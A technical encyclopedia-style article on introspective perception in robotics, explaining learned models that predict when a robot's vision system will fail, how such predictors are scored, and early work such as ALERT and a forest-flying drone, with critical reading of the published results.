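# Introspective perception: models that predict when a robot's vision will fail

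## What a vision failure predictor does and how it is scored

Introspective perception is a method in robotics for predicting when a robot's vision software will be wrong. This software, called the perception system, turns camera images into information the robot can act on, such as its own position, the distance to each surface or a map of obstacles. Often nothing in the system's output reliably distinguishes wrong answers from correct ones. Introspective perception adds a failure predictor, a separate learned model that estimates the perception system's error on the current input. Some papers call this model an introspection function.

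Reflections are one reason a robot might need a failure predictor. A stereo camera measures distance by finding the same point in two images taken side by side and measuring how far it shifts between them; nearer points shift more. The calculation assumes that the light came straight from the surface in view. Over a puddle, the camera picks up a mirror image of what is behind the water, and the calculation places the matched points below the ground. In *IVOA*, Rabiee and Biswas (2019) drove a small wheeled robot through several buildings and over wet and dry pavement, and its stereo obstacle detector marked water reflections as obstacles. On a shiny tile floor, two different stereo methods both measured a reflection as a hole in the ground. In each case the failure predictor, working from the same camera image, flagged the spot as a likely false obstacle. Several newer segmentation networks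 also labelled reflections as obstacles in the tests reported in *Indoor Obstacle Discovery on Reflective Ground via Monocular Camera* (2024).

A robot warned that its vision may fail could slow down, look again from another angle or use a different sensor, instead of braking or detouring around a wet patch it could have crossed. Rabiee and Biswas left responding to warnings for later work, but Daftry, Zeng and colleagues (2016), in *Introspective Perception*, had already built this into a small drone flying through dense forest. Their predictor gave each frame a failure score between 0 and 1. When the score rose above 0.5, the drone abandoned its planned path and made short movements without turning for three seconds, because fast rotation and bad exposure were known to degrade its depth estimates. Normal planning resumed once the score had fallen.

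*Introspection of DNN-based Perception Functions in Automated Driving Systems* (Yatbaz, Dianati and Woodman) lists two ways an automated car can respond to an alarm. It can perform a minimum-risk manoeuvre or hand over to the human driver. Neither is safe in every situation, since a handover is hazardous when a fast reaction is needed and emergency braking may be wrong on a highway (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, 2024). The harm from a false alarm therefore depends heavily on how the robot responds.

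### What counts as an error

Four perception tasks matter here, and "error" means something different in each.

Visual odometry estimates a robot's motion from successive camera images. The relative pose error is the difference between the estimated and true motion over a short stretch. It has a translation part, often given as a percentage of the distance travelled, and a rotation part, given in degrees per metre. Small errors accumulate because each position estimate builds on the previous one.

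Simultaneous localization and mapping (SLAM) builds a map while locating the robot in it. A typical visual SLAM system has a front end that picks out distinctive image points, called features, and matches them across frames, and a back end that finds the camera path and map that best fit those matches. The natural measure for a single feature is reprojection error, the distance in the image between where a mapped point should appear and where the front end detected it. The measures for the whole system are again relative pose error, plus a count of how often the system loses track of its position. The count is needed because Rabiee and Biswas (2023), in *Introspective Perception for Mobile Robots*, could compute relative pose error only where tracking held. If a system gets lost at every hard corner, relative pose error leaves out the errors it would have made there.

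Obstacle detection gives a yes/no answer for each spot of ground. In *IVOA*, the detector had to determine whether the floor was clear within 10 cm of each point on a grid ahead of the robot. A false positive is a report of an obstacle that does not exist, as with the puddle. Missing a real obstacle is a false negative, which is usually worse.

Depth estimation assigns a distance to every pixel. Researchers measure the error in metres or, as in *A Benchmark and a Baseline for Robust Multi-view Depth Estimation* (2022), as absolute relative error, which divides the error by the true distance, so half a metre counts for more at one metre than at forty. The direction of the error also matters, because a distance that is too short creates a false obstacle, while one that is too long hides a real obstacle or makes it seem further away.

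Of the four, only obstacle detection has a ready-made definition of failure. Every pose and depth estimate has some error, so somebody has to choose how much error counts as failure. Rabiee and Biswas used a threshold of 1.0 m in their tests of a depth network. If they had used 20 cm, the same network on the same images would have produced a different list of failures, and the same predictor would have received a different score. Comparisons of failure-prediction results between papers should therefore take the thresholds into account.

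### The error as a function of the image

Rabiee and Biswas give the idea a formal definition in the 2023 paper. Write F for the perception system, z for its sensor input, x for the true state of the world and x̂ for the estimate. Then, in slightly simplified form,

x̂ = F(z) = x + δ, where δ ~ φ(z).

The error δ is drawn at random from a distribution φ that depends on z. A failure predictor is a second model that learns an approximation φ̂(z) from many examples of inputs and the errors that followed. (In the full version, F may also take earlier estimates as input, such as the previous position, and a more general operation replaces the plus sign because rotations do not simply add.)

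Engineers often give a perception system one fixed noise model for all images, rather than one that depends on z. Suppose a stereo camera is typically off by 5 cm on brick and by 1 m on wet tile. A robot that plans with any single figure in between will overestimate the error on brick and dangerously underestimate it on tile.

Rabiee and Biswas treat introspection as a function that maps a perception system to its error predictor, so a new version of the perception system needs a new predictor. They expect small updates to leave the pattern of errors mostly unchanged, in which case brief further training should be enough. Training minimises the mismatch between the probability distributions of predicted and observed errors, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. A robot can often label its own mistakes by comparing data from different sensors or times, so the training examples need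 not come from human annotators.

Designers can choose how much of φ the model should learn. The simplest option is a yes/no forecast. The drone in the forest effectively used one, because its model produced a continuous score but the flight software checked only whether the score exceeded 0.5.

A predictor can give more information by estimating the size of the error. For visual SLAM, Rabiee and Biswas trained a network to predict how large the reprojection error would be for a feature at each pixel. The back end can then give less weight to features on a moving shadow without discarding the whole image.

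The full distribution gives the most information, including the direction of the error. For stereo depth, the same two researchers used a coarse version with three slices, in which the estimate is too short by more than a threshold, within the threshold, or too long by more than the threshold. With a threshold of 1 m, a maximum range of 11 m and predicted probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, spreading each probability evenly over its slice gives densities of 0.06, 0.15 and 0.01 per metre. A planner can infer from these probabilities that a phantom obstacle (estimate too short) is six times as likely as a hidden one (estimate too long), which it could not infer from a 70% chance of failure alone. When the estimate has several components, as a pose does, a common choice is a Gaussian with a covariance matrix, which describes how large the errors are likely to be in each direction and how they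 vary together.

One can reduce a distribution to a size or a yes/no answer, but cannot recover the distribution from either. Rabiee and Biswas compromised on coarse slices because a continuous density is harder to learn.

### Where the warning signal comes from

A predictor can use evidence from three points in the perception pipeline. Input-based prediction uses only the camera image or video. It can run before the perception system has produced any output, and it works for any kind of perception system, including geometric ones that contain no neural network. Activation-based prediction uses the values computed inside the perception network as it processes the image, so it requires a network and access to those values. A predictor can also use the perception system's output. This evidence may be output confidence, a reliability score that the system supplies with its answer, or an inconsistency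 in the answers, such as an object that appears and disappears between frames.

Rahman, Corke and Dayoub (2021) sorted the literature this way in *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception*. Of the 35 entries in their table, 18 use the output, 15 the input and only five the activations, with three entries counted twice because they combine two sources. The table covers the wider field of run-time monitoring, including object detection, segmentation and image classification as well as navigation. Still, activation-based prediction was the least explored option at the time. Direct comparisons are needed to tell whether it works better than prediction from the camera image.

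Rahman and colleagues also distinguish explicit monitoring, which learns from recorded successes and failures, from implicit monitoring, which does not. A failure predictor, as the term is used here, does explicit monitoring. Checking whether two cameras agree is implicit monitoring, as is testing whether an image resembles the training data.

### Hard images and unfamiliar images

Errors have two broad causes. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from noise or missing information in the data. For example, when a corner of a room is in deep shadow, the pixels do not contain enough information to determine its distance, and more training images will not help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model, such as when a segmentation network trained only outdoors has to label a kitchen, and can be reduced with more training data.

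The distinction is useful, but real failures fit it less neatly than the definitions suggest. Rabiee and Biswas count a failure as epistemic whenever a perception model's assumptions break down, such as when a stereo algorithm faces a surface without texture. By that rule the puddle is epistemic too, yet more data won't repair a fixed geometric formula, and the mistake is as regular as any caused by shadow. The label hardly matters for a failure predictor, which can learn to connect puddles with errors if they occur together often enough in its training data. But the predictor is itself a learned model with epistemic gaps, so it can't be relied on to learn a cause of error missing from that data.

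Novelty detection, also called out-of-distribution detection, is a popular alternative that doesn't use the vision system's errors. It checks whether the current image looks unlike the training images. This is based on the assumption that networks do well on familiar inputs and badly on unfamiliar ones, which has exceptions in both directions. A robot may have passed the same glossy corridor a thousand times and misjudged it every time. A building it has never visited may have rough, well-lit walls that any stereo camera can measure. Daftry and colleagues wanted their predictor to catch cases like the corridor, which are "familiar but difficult".

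Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, measured how much detecting novel inputs differs from detecting errors. They define the scope of a model f as the set of inputs on which f gives the right answer, and argue that a safety monitor should reject everything outside that scope. Because they knew the origin of each test image, they could simulate a perfect novelty detector and count how many of the classifier's errors it caught. The tests covered 27 datasets and two network designs. With images of entirely new categories, the most favourable case for novelty detection, the median share of errors caught was below 93%. A classifier is always wrong about categories it has no name for, but a perfect detector catches all of those errors, so the errors it missed were all on familiar kinds of images. The share caught was even lower for altered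 images and deliberate attacks.

Novelty detection also discards correct answers. In one example from the paper, a classifier was right on 93.7% of ordinary pictures and 80.4% of the same pictures after the researchers doubled their brightness. A detector that rejected all the brightened pictures would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one. These percentages do not carry over to a robot's depth map, because they come from small-image classifiers and depend on how the experimenters mixed familiar and unfamiliar pictures. But a novelty detector on a robot can also discard correct outputs. Guérin and colleagues also compared six existing monitors and found that their ranking changed with the goal, so a good result on novelty detection is weak evidence that a monitor can predict errors.

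### Scoring the ranking

The most direct test of a failure predictor is to discard the inputs where it rates failure most likely and check whether the average error on the rest falls. An error-coverage curve plots this average error against the share of inputs kept.

If five frames have depth errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.4 and 1.1 m, their average error is 0.4 m. A perfect predictor rejects the 1.1 m frame first, which lowers the average of the other four to 0.225 m. A predictor that swaps only the two worst frames rejects the 0.4 m frame first, which leaves the average at 0.4 m.

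| Frames kept | Perfect ranking | Two worst frames swapped | Random order, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.400 m | 0.400 m | 0.400 m |
| 4 | 0.225 m | 0.400 m | 0.400 m |
| 3 | 0.167 m | 0.167 m | 0.400 m |
| 2 | 0.150 m | 0.150 m | 0.400 m |
| 1 | 0.100 m | 0.100 m | 0.400 m |

A predictor can do worse than chance. One that began by rejecting the best frame would raise the average to 0.475 m.

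Daftry and colleagues used a version of this curve for whole images, with perfect and random rankings as the bounds. Work on optical flow and depth uses the same kind of curve for single pixels, called a sparsification plot. *Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) subtracts the perfect curve from the measured one, because the perfect curve depends on each perception system's errors. The area under the resulting sparsification error curve (AUSE) is ideally zero. In the table, the measured and perfect curves differ in one row, by 0.175 m, which averages to 0.035 m over the five rows. *Adaptive confidence thresholding for monocular depth estimation* (2020) adds a measure of the gain over a random ranking (AURG), for which higher is better. In the table, the imperfect predictor gains about 0.16 m on average.

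AUSE is expressed in the units of the error metric used to compute it, so values based on different metrics are not directly comparable. *GauSS-MI* (2025), on 3D reconstruction, uses mean absolute error, while *Revisiting Gradient-based Uncertainty for Monocular Depth Estimation* (2025) uses absolute relative error. A method may get a low AUSE by identifying the least accurate pixels within each image, which in the 2020 depth study lay mostly along object boundaries and in the sky. A drone about to choose a flight path needs a different skill, recognising when the whole image is bad.

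### Scoring yes/no warnings

Once there is a threshold for failure, the usual statistics for binary tests apply. Recall is the share of failures that trigger a warning. Precision is the share of warnings that are correct. The false-alarm rate is the share of good frames that trigger a warning.

AUROC combines recall and false-alarm rate over all possible warning thresholds. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. If two failures score 0.9 and 0.4, and three successes score 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1, the failure has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is about 0.83.

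AUROC doesn't depend on how common failures are, so when failures are rare, a predictor can score well even though most of its warnings are false. If 100 of 10,000 frames are failures, a predictor that catches 95% of them at a 5% false-alarm rate has an AUROC of at least 0.90. But it gives 95 true warnings and 495 false ones (5% of the 9,900 good frames), so its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is only 16%. If 1,000 of the frames were failures instead, the same predictor would give 950 true warnings and 450 false ones, a precision of 68%, with no change in AUROC.

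The cameras in *IVOA* run at 30 frames a second, so 10,000 frames last about five and a half minutes. False alarms would tend to come in runs because neighbouring frames look alike, but a drone that spent three seconds on evasive movements after each run might still make little progress. Accuracy is even less useful, because the predictor in the example is right on 95% of frames, while one that never gave a warning would be right on 99%. For data this imbalanced, Ferreira and colleagues recommend the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPR). A random predictor's AUPR is roughly the share of frames that are failures, which is 0.01 here.

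Familiar metric names in published tables can be misleading. In the 2023 paper by Rabiee and Biswas, one uncertainty method has a recall of 0.50 even though it predicted almost no failures. The figure is evidently the average of its recall on good pixels, which is nearly 100%, and its recall on failures, which is nearly 0%.

### Scoring the probabilities

A failure predictor is calibrated if its predicted probabilities match the observed failure frequencies, so about one in five of the frames given a 20% risk should fail. A planner needs calibrated probabilities to weigh the risk of a shortcut against the length of a detour. AUROC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on how the risk scores rank the frames, and halving every score doesn't change the ranking. Calibration alone is not enough, because a predictor that assigned a 1% risk to every frame in the example above would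 be perfectly calibrated but couldn't identify which frames were more likely to fail.

Negative log likelihood tests both properties together. It averages the negative logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each actual outcome, so lower is better. When a frame fails, the penalty is 0.11 if the predicted risk was 90%, 0.69 if it was 50%, and 4.6 if it was 1%. Confident mistakes dominate the average, which suits a safety application. For a full error distribution, the score uses the predicted density at the observed error. A density can exceed 1, so this score can be negative, unlike the score for yes/no outcomes. Rabiee and Biswas report values between −0.87 and −0.62 in a table of failure predictions on familiar data. Whatever convention produced these values, it is safe to use them to rank methods within that table, but not to compare them with results from other papers.

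All these measures use recorded data and may count a missed pedestrian the same as a misplaced leaf. Ferreira and colleagues cite work in which simulated driving exposed safety violations that offline tests had missed, and they argue for also testing the predictor inside the complete system. Daftry and colleagues did this by measuring the average distance the drone flew before its pilot had to intervene. Such a result depends on the emergency manoeuvres as much as on the predictor. It should also be reported with a measure of lost time, because a robot could avoid collisions by stopping permanently at the first warning.

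## Judging the camera image itself, 2013–2016

In the early 2010s, the usual way to catch a vision system's mistakes was to check the system's own confidence. A classifier, a program that sorts images into categories such as "pedestrian" and "background", can attach a probability to each answer. If the probability is near 50%, the robot can treat the answer as doubtful and slow down. This works only if the classifier gives its wrong answers low probabilities, but common classifiers sometimes give them probabilities near 100%.

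The term "introspection" first had a broader meaning in field robotics. *Robotic Introspection for Exploration and Mapping of Subterranean Environments* (Morris, 2007) used it for a robot that monitors its own operating state, which can become unclear when hardware fails or software assumptions are invalid. Morris tested the idea underground. A 2013 conference paper narrowed the term to classifiers, and Grimmett, Triebel and colleagues extended that paper in *Introspective Classification for Robot Perception* (2016). They call a classifier introspective if it is confident when it is right and uncertain when it is wrong.

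### Confidence on unfamiliar images

Training examples rarely determine exactly where the boundary between two categories should lie. A support vector machine (SVM) uses the boundary that leaves the widest gap between the two groups of examples, and bases its confidence on an image's distance from that boundary. An image unlike anything in the training data can lie far from the boundary, so the SVM may classify it with high confidence. A Gaussian process classifier averages over all the boundaries that fit the examples. Their predictions are similar near the training data but differ further away, which pulls the average probability towards 50%.

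Grimmett and colleagues tested whether this difference shows up in practice. They trained seven classifiers to tell stop signs from signs that prohibit lorries, with 200 images of each. All seven sorted another 400 images of the same two signs without a single error, so the usual accuracy measures could not tell them apart. The researchers then showed them other road signs, such as "keep left", for which neither answer is correct and a good classifier should be unsure. They measured uncertainty by normalised entropy, which for two categories is

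H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p),

where p is the probability of one of them. H is 0 for complete certainty and 1 for an even split. The table gives the lowest and highest averages over five unfamiliar signs for five of the classifiers.

| Classifier | How it decides | Mean entropy on unfamiliar signs |
|---|---|---|
| LogitBoost | One boundary built from many simple rules | 0.01–0.06 |
| Linear SVM | One straight boundary | 0.18–0.71 |
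| Non-linear SVM | One curved boundary | 0.41–0.64 |
| Random forest | Vote among 500 decision trees | 0.39–0.90 |
| Non-linear Gaussian process | Average over many boundaries | 0.55–0.93 |

An entropy of 0.93 corresponds to a probability of about 65%, and 0.06 to more than 99%. LogitBoost therefore assigned almost all the probability to one of the two signs it was trained on, even though the sign in the image was neither of them.

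The harder question was whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better decisions. Suppose a needless stop carries a penalty of 1 and driving into an obstacle a penalty of C. To minimise its expected penalty, a robot should drive on only if the probability of an obstacle is below 1/(1 + C), which is about 0.1% when C is 1,000. Grimmett and colleagues raised C from 1 to 10 million on three datasets (traffic lights, pedestrians and cars). They first concluded that classifiers that average over many boundaries make better decisions and would cause fewer catastrophic accidents.

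They later withdrew that conclusion in a published correction. Because of a setting in the calibration step, the SVMs never returned probabilities between roughly one in a million and 0.25%, and some values that should have fallen in this range came out below it. With C at 1,000, a robot should stop when the probability of an obstacle is 0.2%, but it drives on if the classifier returns one in ten million instead. After the researchers fixed the setting, the differences between classifiers were too small to affect decisions consistently. No classifier reliably avoided catastrophic mistakes on all three datasets while staying confident about its correct answers. The random forest avoided these mistakes only by being unsure about everything.

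The road-sign result still held after the correction, but it concerns unfamiliar images. Uncertainty that grows with distance from the training data has the same weakness as novelty detection, since it can miss images that are familiar but difficult. The approach also requires a classifier, and many of a robot's vision systems compute geometry instead.

### ALERT: learning from past accuracy

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2014), in *Predicting Failures of Vision Systems*, trained a second model to assess a vision system's input, without changing the system itself. They took the idea partly from biometrics, where a fingerprint reader may rate the quality of a scan to predict whether matching will succeed. "Quality" in this sense depends on the system that uses the image. A sharp, well-exposed photograph of a puddle, for example, is a poor input for a stereo obstacle detector.

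The ALERT method first runs the vision system on images with known answers and records its accuracy on each. It describes every image with 14 generic features, including colour, texture, edge directions and overall scene layout. An SVM learns to predict the recorded accuracy from these features, either as a yes/no label or as a number, depending on the task. Once trained, ALERT can predict the vision system's accuracy on a new image from that image alone.

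Zhang and colleagues address the objection that anyone who can predict a system's mistakes could use the same information to build a better system. They reply that some vision systems are fixed geometric procedures with nothing to train, and that others have so many possible outputs that knowing an answer is wrong hardly helps to find the right one. A segmentation system, for example, assigns a category to every pixel, and a warning that the result is poor does not identify which pixels to change. The reply is weaker for yes/no classifiers, because if one answer is wrong, the other must be right. For these classifiers, they argue that ALERT mostly finds images on which the answer is close to a guess, such as a black-and-white photograph given to a detector of red objects.

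They tested the same 14 features on very different tasks:

- segmentation of images from a ground robot into eight categories such as grass, asphalt and sky, and of varied photographs into 20 object categories and background;
- estimation of vanishing points, the points where parallel lines in a room appear to meet, in 301 indoor photographs;
- estimation of a camera's focal length and orientation from 519 photographs of bedrooms and living rooms;
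- prediction of how memorable people will find a photograph, on 2,222 images.

ALERT flagged frames with strong shadows or bad exposure in the robot's footage. In the indoor photographs, it flagged views where the room's main directions were hard to see, for instance because the ceiling was out of frame.

One of the two measures Zhang and colleagues proposed is an error-coverage curve, or its equivalent for accuracy, with the "declaration rate" on the horizontal axis. They define this rate as the share of images on which the system declines to answer, but their procedure and results use it as the share it does answer. On this measure, ALERT did better than chance on every task. Where the vision system had its own confidence score, that score often did better than ALERT, and adding the two scores together did better than either alone.

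The other measure, the risk-averse metric, gives the system 1 point for a correct answer, −0.5 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. At best, ALERT reportedly earned seven times as many points as answering every time. That result does not fit the stated set-up, in which 65% of images count as correctly processed. Always answering would earn 0.65 − 0.35 × 0.5 = 0.475 points per image, and even a perfect predictor could earn only 0.65.

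The numbers fit if 65% of the images were failures. Always answering would then earn 0.35 − 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.025 points and a perfect predictor would earn 0.35, so a sevenfold gain would mean 0.175, or half the perfect score. Results from varying the penalty for a wrong answer support this reading. Zhang and colleagues found that ALERT helped for penalties from 0.14 to 9 on one task, but only from 0.41 to 0.67 on another. Any such range has to include the penalty at which always answering and never answering earn the same. That penalty is 0.54 if 35% of answers are right and 1.86 if 65% are. All six published ranges include 0.54, but three exclude 1.86. The sevenfold figure is therefore large partly because always answering earns close to zero, and the curves are a better guide to how well ALERT works.

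ALERT had its clearest advantage over confidence in a different experiment. The vision systems detected attributes, such as whether an animal is striped or a person is wearing sunglasses, in images of categories missing from their training data. A second program then used the attributes to identify the category from a written description. For each image, it left out the attributes that ALERT flagged, on average 12 of 85 for animals and 32 of 102 for scenes. This improved recognition on all four datasets, and by more than leaving out the least confident attributes did. But ALERT's features here were the attribute detectors' own outputs, so the result is not evidence for judging the image alone.

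### A failure predictor for a forest drone

Daftry and colleagues applied the idea to a flying robot two years later. Martial Hebert of Carnegie Mellon University worked on both projects. The drone had one forward-facing camera and built its depth maps by visual odometry. Its planner had a library of 78 possible paths, each 5 metres long, and used the depth map to check which were free of trees.

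The researchers based their training label on that decision. During data collection, the drone also carried a stereo camera. For each frame, they worked out which paths were clear according to the single camera and which according to the stereo camera, and the label was the share of paths on which the two cameras agreed. If the cameras agreed on 70 of the 78 paths, the frame scored 0.90. The robot could therefore produce self-supervised labels for hours of video without human annotation.

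This label ignores depth errors that don't affect the choice of path, such as a wrong distance to a hillside far behind the trees. But it counts a path wrongly marked as clear the same as one wrongly marked as blocked, although only the first can cause a crash. If the depth map misses a thin trunk that blocks four paths, the frame still scores 0.95. Glare or a lack of texture can also affect the stereo camera, and then the supposed ground truth is wrong.

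The predictor had two streams, both modelled on AlexNet, a 2012 image-classification network. The spatial stream received a single frame, shrunk to 227 × 227 pixels. The temporal stream received optical flow (an estimate of how far each pixel has moved between frames) stacked over several consecutive frames. This stream matters because fast rotation disrupts visual odometry but may leave little sign in a single frame. Each stream passed its input through five feature-extraction layers and two fully connected layers. A further layer merged the results into one list of numbers, which a linear SVM turned into the failure score.

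There was too little forest footage to train such a network from scratch, so the researchers started the spatial stream with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the temporal stream with weights learned on about 20,000 short videos of human actions.

Their own dataset, BIRD, has 60,000 images from summer and winter, with varied light and tree density. They trained on 50,000 and held back 10,000 for testing, keeping contiguous sequences together. At 20 frames a second, neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split would have placed near-copies of the test images in the training set. Zhang and colleagues had used random splits for ALERT, which matters little for unrelated photographs but could inflate the results on a robot's video. The BIRD split still did not test the predictor in a new forest. *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor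 Environments* (2016), a companion paper from the same project, describes training and test sets of the same sizes and gives a single site for both.

### Results on recorded images

Daftry and colleagues drew error-coverage curves for three ways of estimating depth: the drone's visual odometry, a neural network that estimates depth from one image, and an older regression method. They compared their predictor with the estimator's own uncertainty, which they measured as the variance of the depth estimates averaged over all pixels. The paper repeats ALERT's slip, but with a different term. It defines "failure rate" as the share of images on which the system declines to answer, but the curves use it as the share of images kept, so the error should rise from left to right.

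The image-based predictor beat the variance score for all three estimators. The gap was widest for the regression method, the least accurate of the three, whose variance ranked images hardly better than chance. With ALERT, by contrast, the system's own confidence had often beaten the image-based predictor. The two findings are compatible because the quality of a confidence score depends on the system that produces it, and averaging over all pixels gives a crude score. Like Zhang and colleagues, the researchers expected a combination of both signals to do best.

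The method can be applied to any vision system, but a trained predictor is specific to one, because its training labels record that system's mistakes. The predictor can run without the depth estimator, which is claimed to save computation, but its temporal stream needs dense optical flow for every frame, which also takes considerable computation.

In a master's thesis on the same project, *Towards Scalable Visual Navigation of Micro Aerial Vehicles*, Daftry (2016) adds that the two-stream network did better than both the spatial stream alone and hand-crafted features like those in ALERT. The accompanying chart shows only the full network, the variance score and the two bounds, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

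### Results in flight

In tests, the drone flew through dense forest near Pittsburgh at 1.5 m/s, on a light tether that federal rules required. Daftry and colleagues report that it averaged more than 1,000 metres between pilot interventions with the failure predictor and its evasive moves. The companion paper, *Robust Monocular Flight in Cluttered Outdoor Environments*, gives 580 metres without the predictor.

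Both averages are probably based on only a few interventions. The companion paper describes about 2 km of flight in total, which would mean three or four interventions at an average of 580 metres per intervention. Daftry and colleagues give neither a total distance nor a count. With so few interventions, one gust or one easy stretch of forest could change the average by hundreds of metres.

The density of the forest is also uncertain. Both papers give one tree per 6 × 6 metres for the low-density area and one per 12 × 12 metres for the high-density area, which is the wrong way round. The simplest explanation is that someone swapped the figures, in which case the dense area had one tree per 36 square metres. But for another set of flights in the same thesis, Daftry gives 6 × 6 metres for low density and 3 × 3 for high, so "12 × 12" may be a mistake for "3 × 3", which would mean one tree per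 9 square metres. This uncertainty affects comparisons with other drones and the finding that the predictor helped more in the dense area.

A larger problem is that the flights tested the alarms and the evasive moves together. Each alarm set off moves sideways or up and down, which might help even if the alarms came at random. A drone with one camera measures depth from the apparent shift of objects as it moves, and flying straight ahead produces the least shift. Any sideways move therefore gives the depth estimator better data, whether or not its last estimate was bad. The evasive moves also reduce the time spent flying forwards on a planned path, so the drone has fewer chances to hit a tree.

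A cleaner test would have compared the predictor with random alarms that came at the same rate and triggered the same evasive moves. The closest comparison is a flight chart in Daftry's thesis, which covers versions of the drone with the predictor, without it, and "with confidence". The version with the predictor flew furthest. Daftry does not say whether the confidence version used the same evasive moves. If it did, its shorter distance is evidence that the image-based alarms were better timed.

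The alarms during flight are also hard to judge. The drone had no ground truth on these flights, as Daftry and colleagues acknowledge, so nobody can say how many alarms were false. They show examples triggered by glare, by fast rotation and by open ground, which was missing from the training data, and they call the glare alarms correct predictions. The open-ground alarms are the most doubtful, since the predictor may have reacted to an unfamiliar scene on which the depth map was fine.

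### Learning which way to move

Saxena, Kurtz and Hebert (2017), in *Learning Robust Failure Response for Autonomous Vision Based Flight*, kept the failure predictor and replaced the hand-designed reaction with a learned one. After the predictor raised an alarm, the drone chose among four five-second moves: drift left, drift right, turn 45° left or turn 45° right. The hand-designed moves had avoided turning, but a slow turn can point the camera away from the sun.

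To collect training data, the researchers carried the drone through a forest for more than 20 km. At each alarm they carried out one of the four moves and recorded whether the vision system recovered. This produced only 825 examples, so they used several distinct frames from each, for a total of 7,539 images. They then trained two SVMs on the features from the predictor's spatial stream. One learned which move had been made in the cases that ended in recovery, and the other did the same for the cases that did not. For a new image x, the drone picks the move y with the highest ratio

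p₊(y | x) / p₋(y | x),

where p₊ comes from the first SVM and p₋ from the second. If p₊ is 0.4 and p₋ is 0.2 for a left turn, the ratio is 2, and the turn beats a rightward drift with 0.3 and 0.3.

| Test | Learned choice | Random choice |
|---|---|---|
| Carried by hand, over 3 km | 69% recovered | 45% recovered |
| In flight, over 6 km | 66% recovered | 43% recovered |

The same predictor raised the alarms in both columns, so the difference comes from the choice of move. The pilot took over after three failed moves in a row, or when the drone came dangerously close to an obstacle. If successive attempts were independent, all three would fail after about 4% of alarms with the learned choice and 19% with the random one. With the learned choice, the drone averaged more than 1,200 metres between interventions in forest with about one tree per 8 square metres.

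The drone carried no stereo camera to check its depth maps, so "recovery" evidently meant only that the predictor's alarm had stopped. A move to a view that the predictor wrongly rated as reliable would have counted as a success. The longer distance between interventions suggests that this was not typical, but it and the earlier 1,000 metres come from different flights, and the difference between them is modest.

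Saxena and colleagues report distances and recovery rates but no flight times, though the training walks give a rough idea of how much time the alarms took. There were 825 alarms in 20 km, or one about every 24 metres, which the drone covers in 16 seconds. If alarms were as frequent in flight, the drone would have spent at least a quarter of its time on recovery moves. Saxena and colleagues report that bad lighting, such as overexposure or strong shadows, triggered most of the alarms. They suggest image processing that removes the effects of illumination, which would prevent many failures instead of predicting them.

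In a thesis later the same year, *Supervised Learning of Corrective Maneuvers for Vision-Based Autonomous Flight*, Saxena (2017) let the drone make a corrective move before any alarm, whenever it predicted that the move would improve its view.

### Image-quality checks in 2025 and 2026

If most failures come from bad light, blur or smoke, a robot could measure those conditions directly. Daftry and colleagues had considered hand-written tests for this and argued that no one can anticipate every condition a robot will meet. Engineers still use such tests because they need no training data and their alarms are easy to explain. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) lists several from work on SLAM and related methods: measures of image quality and sharpness, of how many distinctive points stay in view from one frame to the next, and of how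 fast the scene is moving. Like the drone system with its recovery moves, the framework also controls the robot's motion, generating movements that make a suspected fault easier to diagnose.

*FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) shows that a simple check can work well in the right conditions. The system estimates a robot's motion from a camera, a laser scanner, motion sensors, the wheels and radar, and continuously scores how well the camera can observe its surroundings. In one test in a smoke-filled tunnel, the score fell below a fixed threshold at the 10-metre mark, and the system stopped using the camera and brought in the radar. At 53 metres the score had recovered to 0.66, and the system resumed using the camera. Two systems without such a check kept using the smoky images, and their position estimates diverged until they failed.

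Two other systems in the same comparison lacked the check but did not fail in the smoke, although their visual results became much worse. The full version of *FIRE-LIVWO* also had radar, which works in smoke, so it is difficult to tell how much of its success came from recognising the smoke and how much from the radar. The drone flights ten years earlier had the same problem.

Researchers now also study the choice of response itself. In a survey of machine-learning models that "know what they don't know", Ruggieri and Pugnana distinguish four options: give no answer, pass the input to another model, pass it to a human expert, or report the uncertainty along with the answer. The smoke-filled tunnel example resembles the second, with other sensors in place of another model. A hand-written check of sharpness or contrast suits the tunnel because smoke degrades the whole image, but it would miss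 a clear reflection in a puddle.

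## Predicting odometry and localisation error, 2013–2026

The system in the smoke-filled tunnel switched off its doubtful camera, but a robot can also give such a camera less weight. Most mobile robots estimate their motion from several sensors, such as a camera, a laser scanner and an inertial measurement unit (IMU), which senses rotation and acceleration. A program such as a Kalman filter combines the measurements, and it needs a covariance for each one to calculate its weight.

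Suppose a robot's wheel sensors measure a forward motion of 1.00 m and its camera measures 1.30 m. If the filter trusts both equally, it takes the average, 1.15 m. But the robot is in a dark corridor, and a failure predictor puts the standard deviation of the camera's error at 0.20 m, against 0.05 m for the wheels. The best weights are the inverse squares of these numbers, 400 for the wheels and 25 for the camera, which gives

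(400 × 1.00 + 25 × 1.30) / (400 + 25) ≈ 1.018 m.

### Why a fixed covariance fails

*MAC-I²* (Fei, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) notes that VINS-Mono, a well-known system that combines a camera with an IMU, uses a fixed covariance that assumes an error of 1.5 pixels for every image point. If an engineer had tuned the camera in the example in a bright room and fixed its standard deviation at 0.05 m, the filter would return 1.15 m in the dark corridor, with a standard deviation of only 0.035 m. Nothing in that output would alert the planner to the problem.

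*CELLO* (Vega-Brown, Bachrach and colleagues, 2013) describes the trade-off in choosing a fixed covariance for a four-rotor drone that measured its motion with a downward-facing camera. A small value lets bad images throw the position estimate off completely, while a large one wastes good measurements because the filter is slow to use new data.

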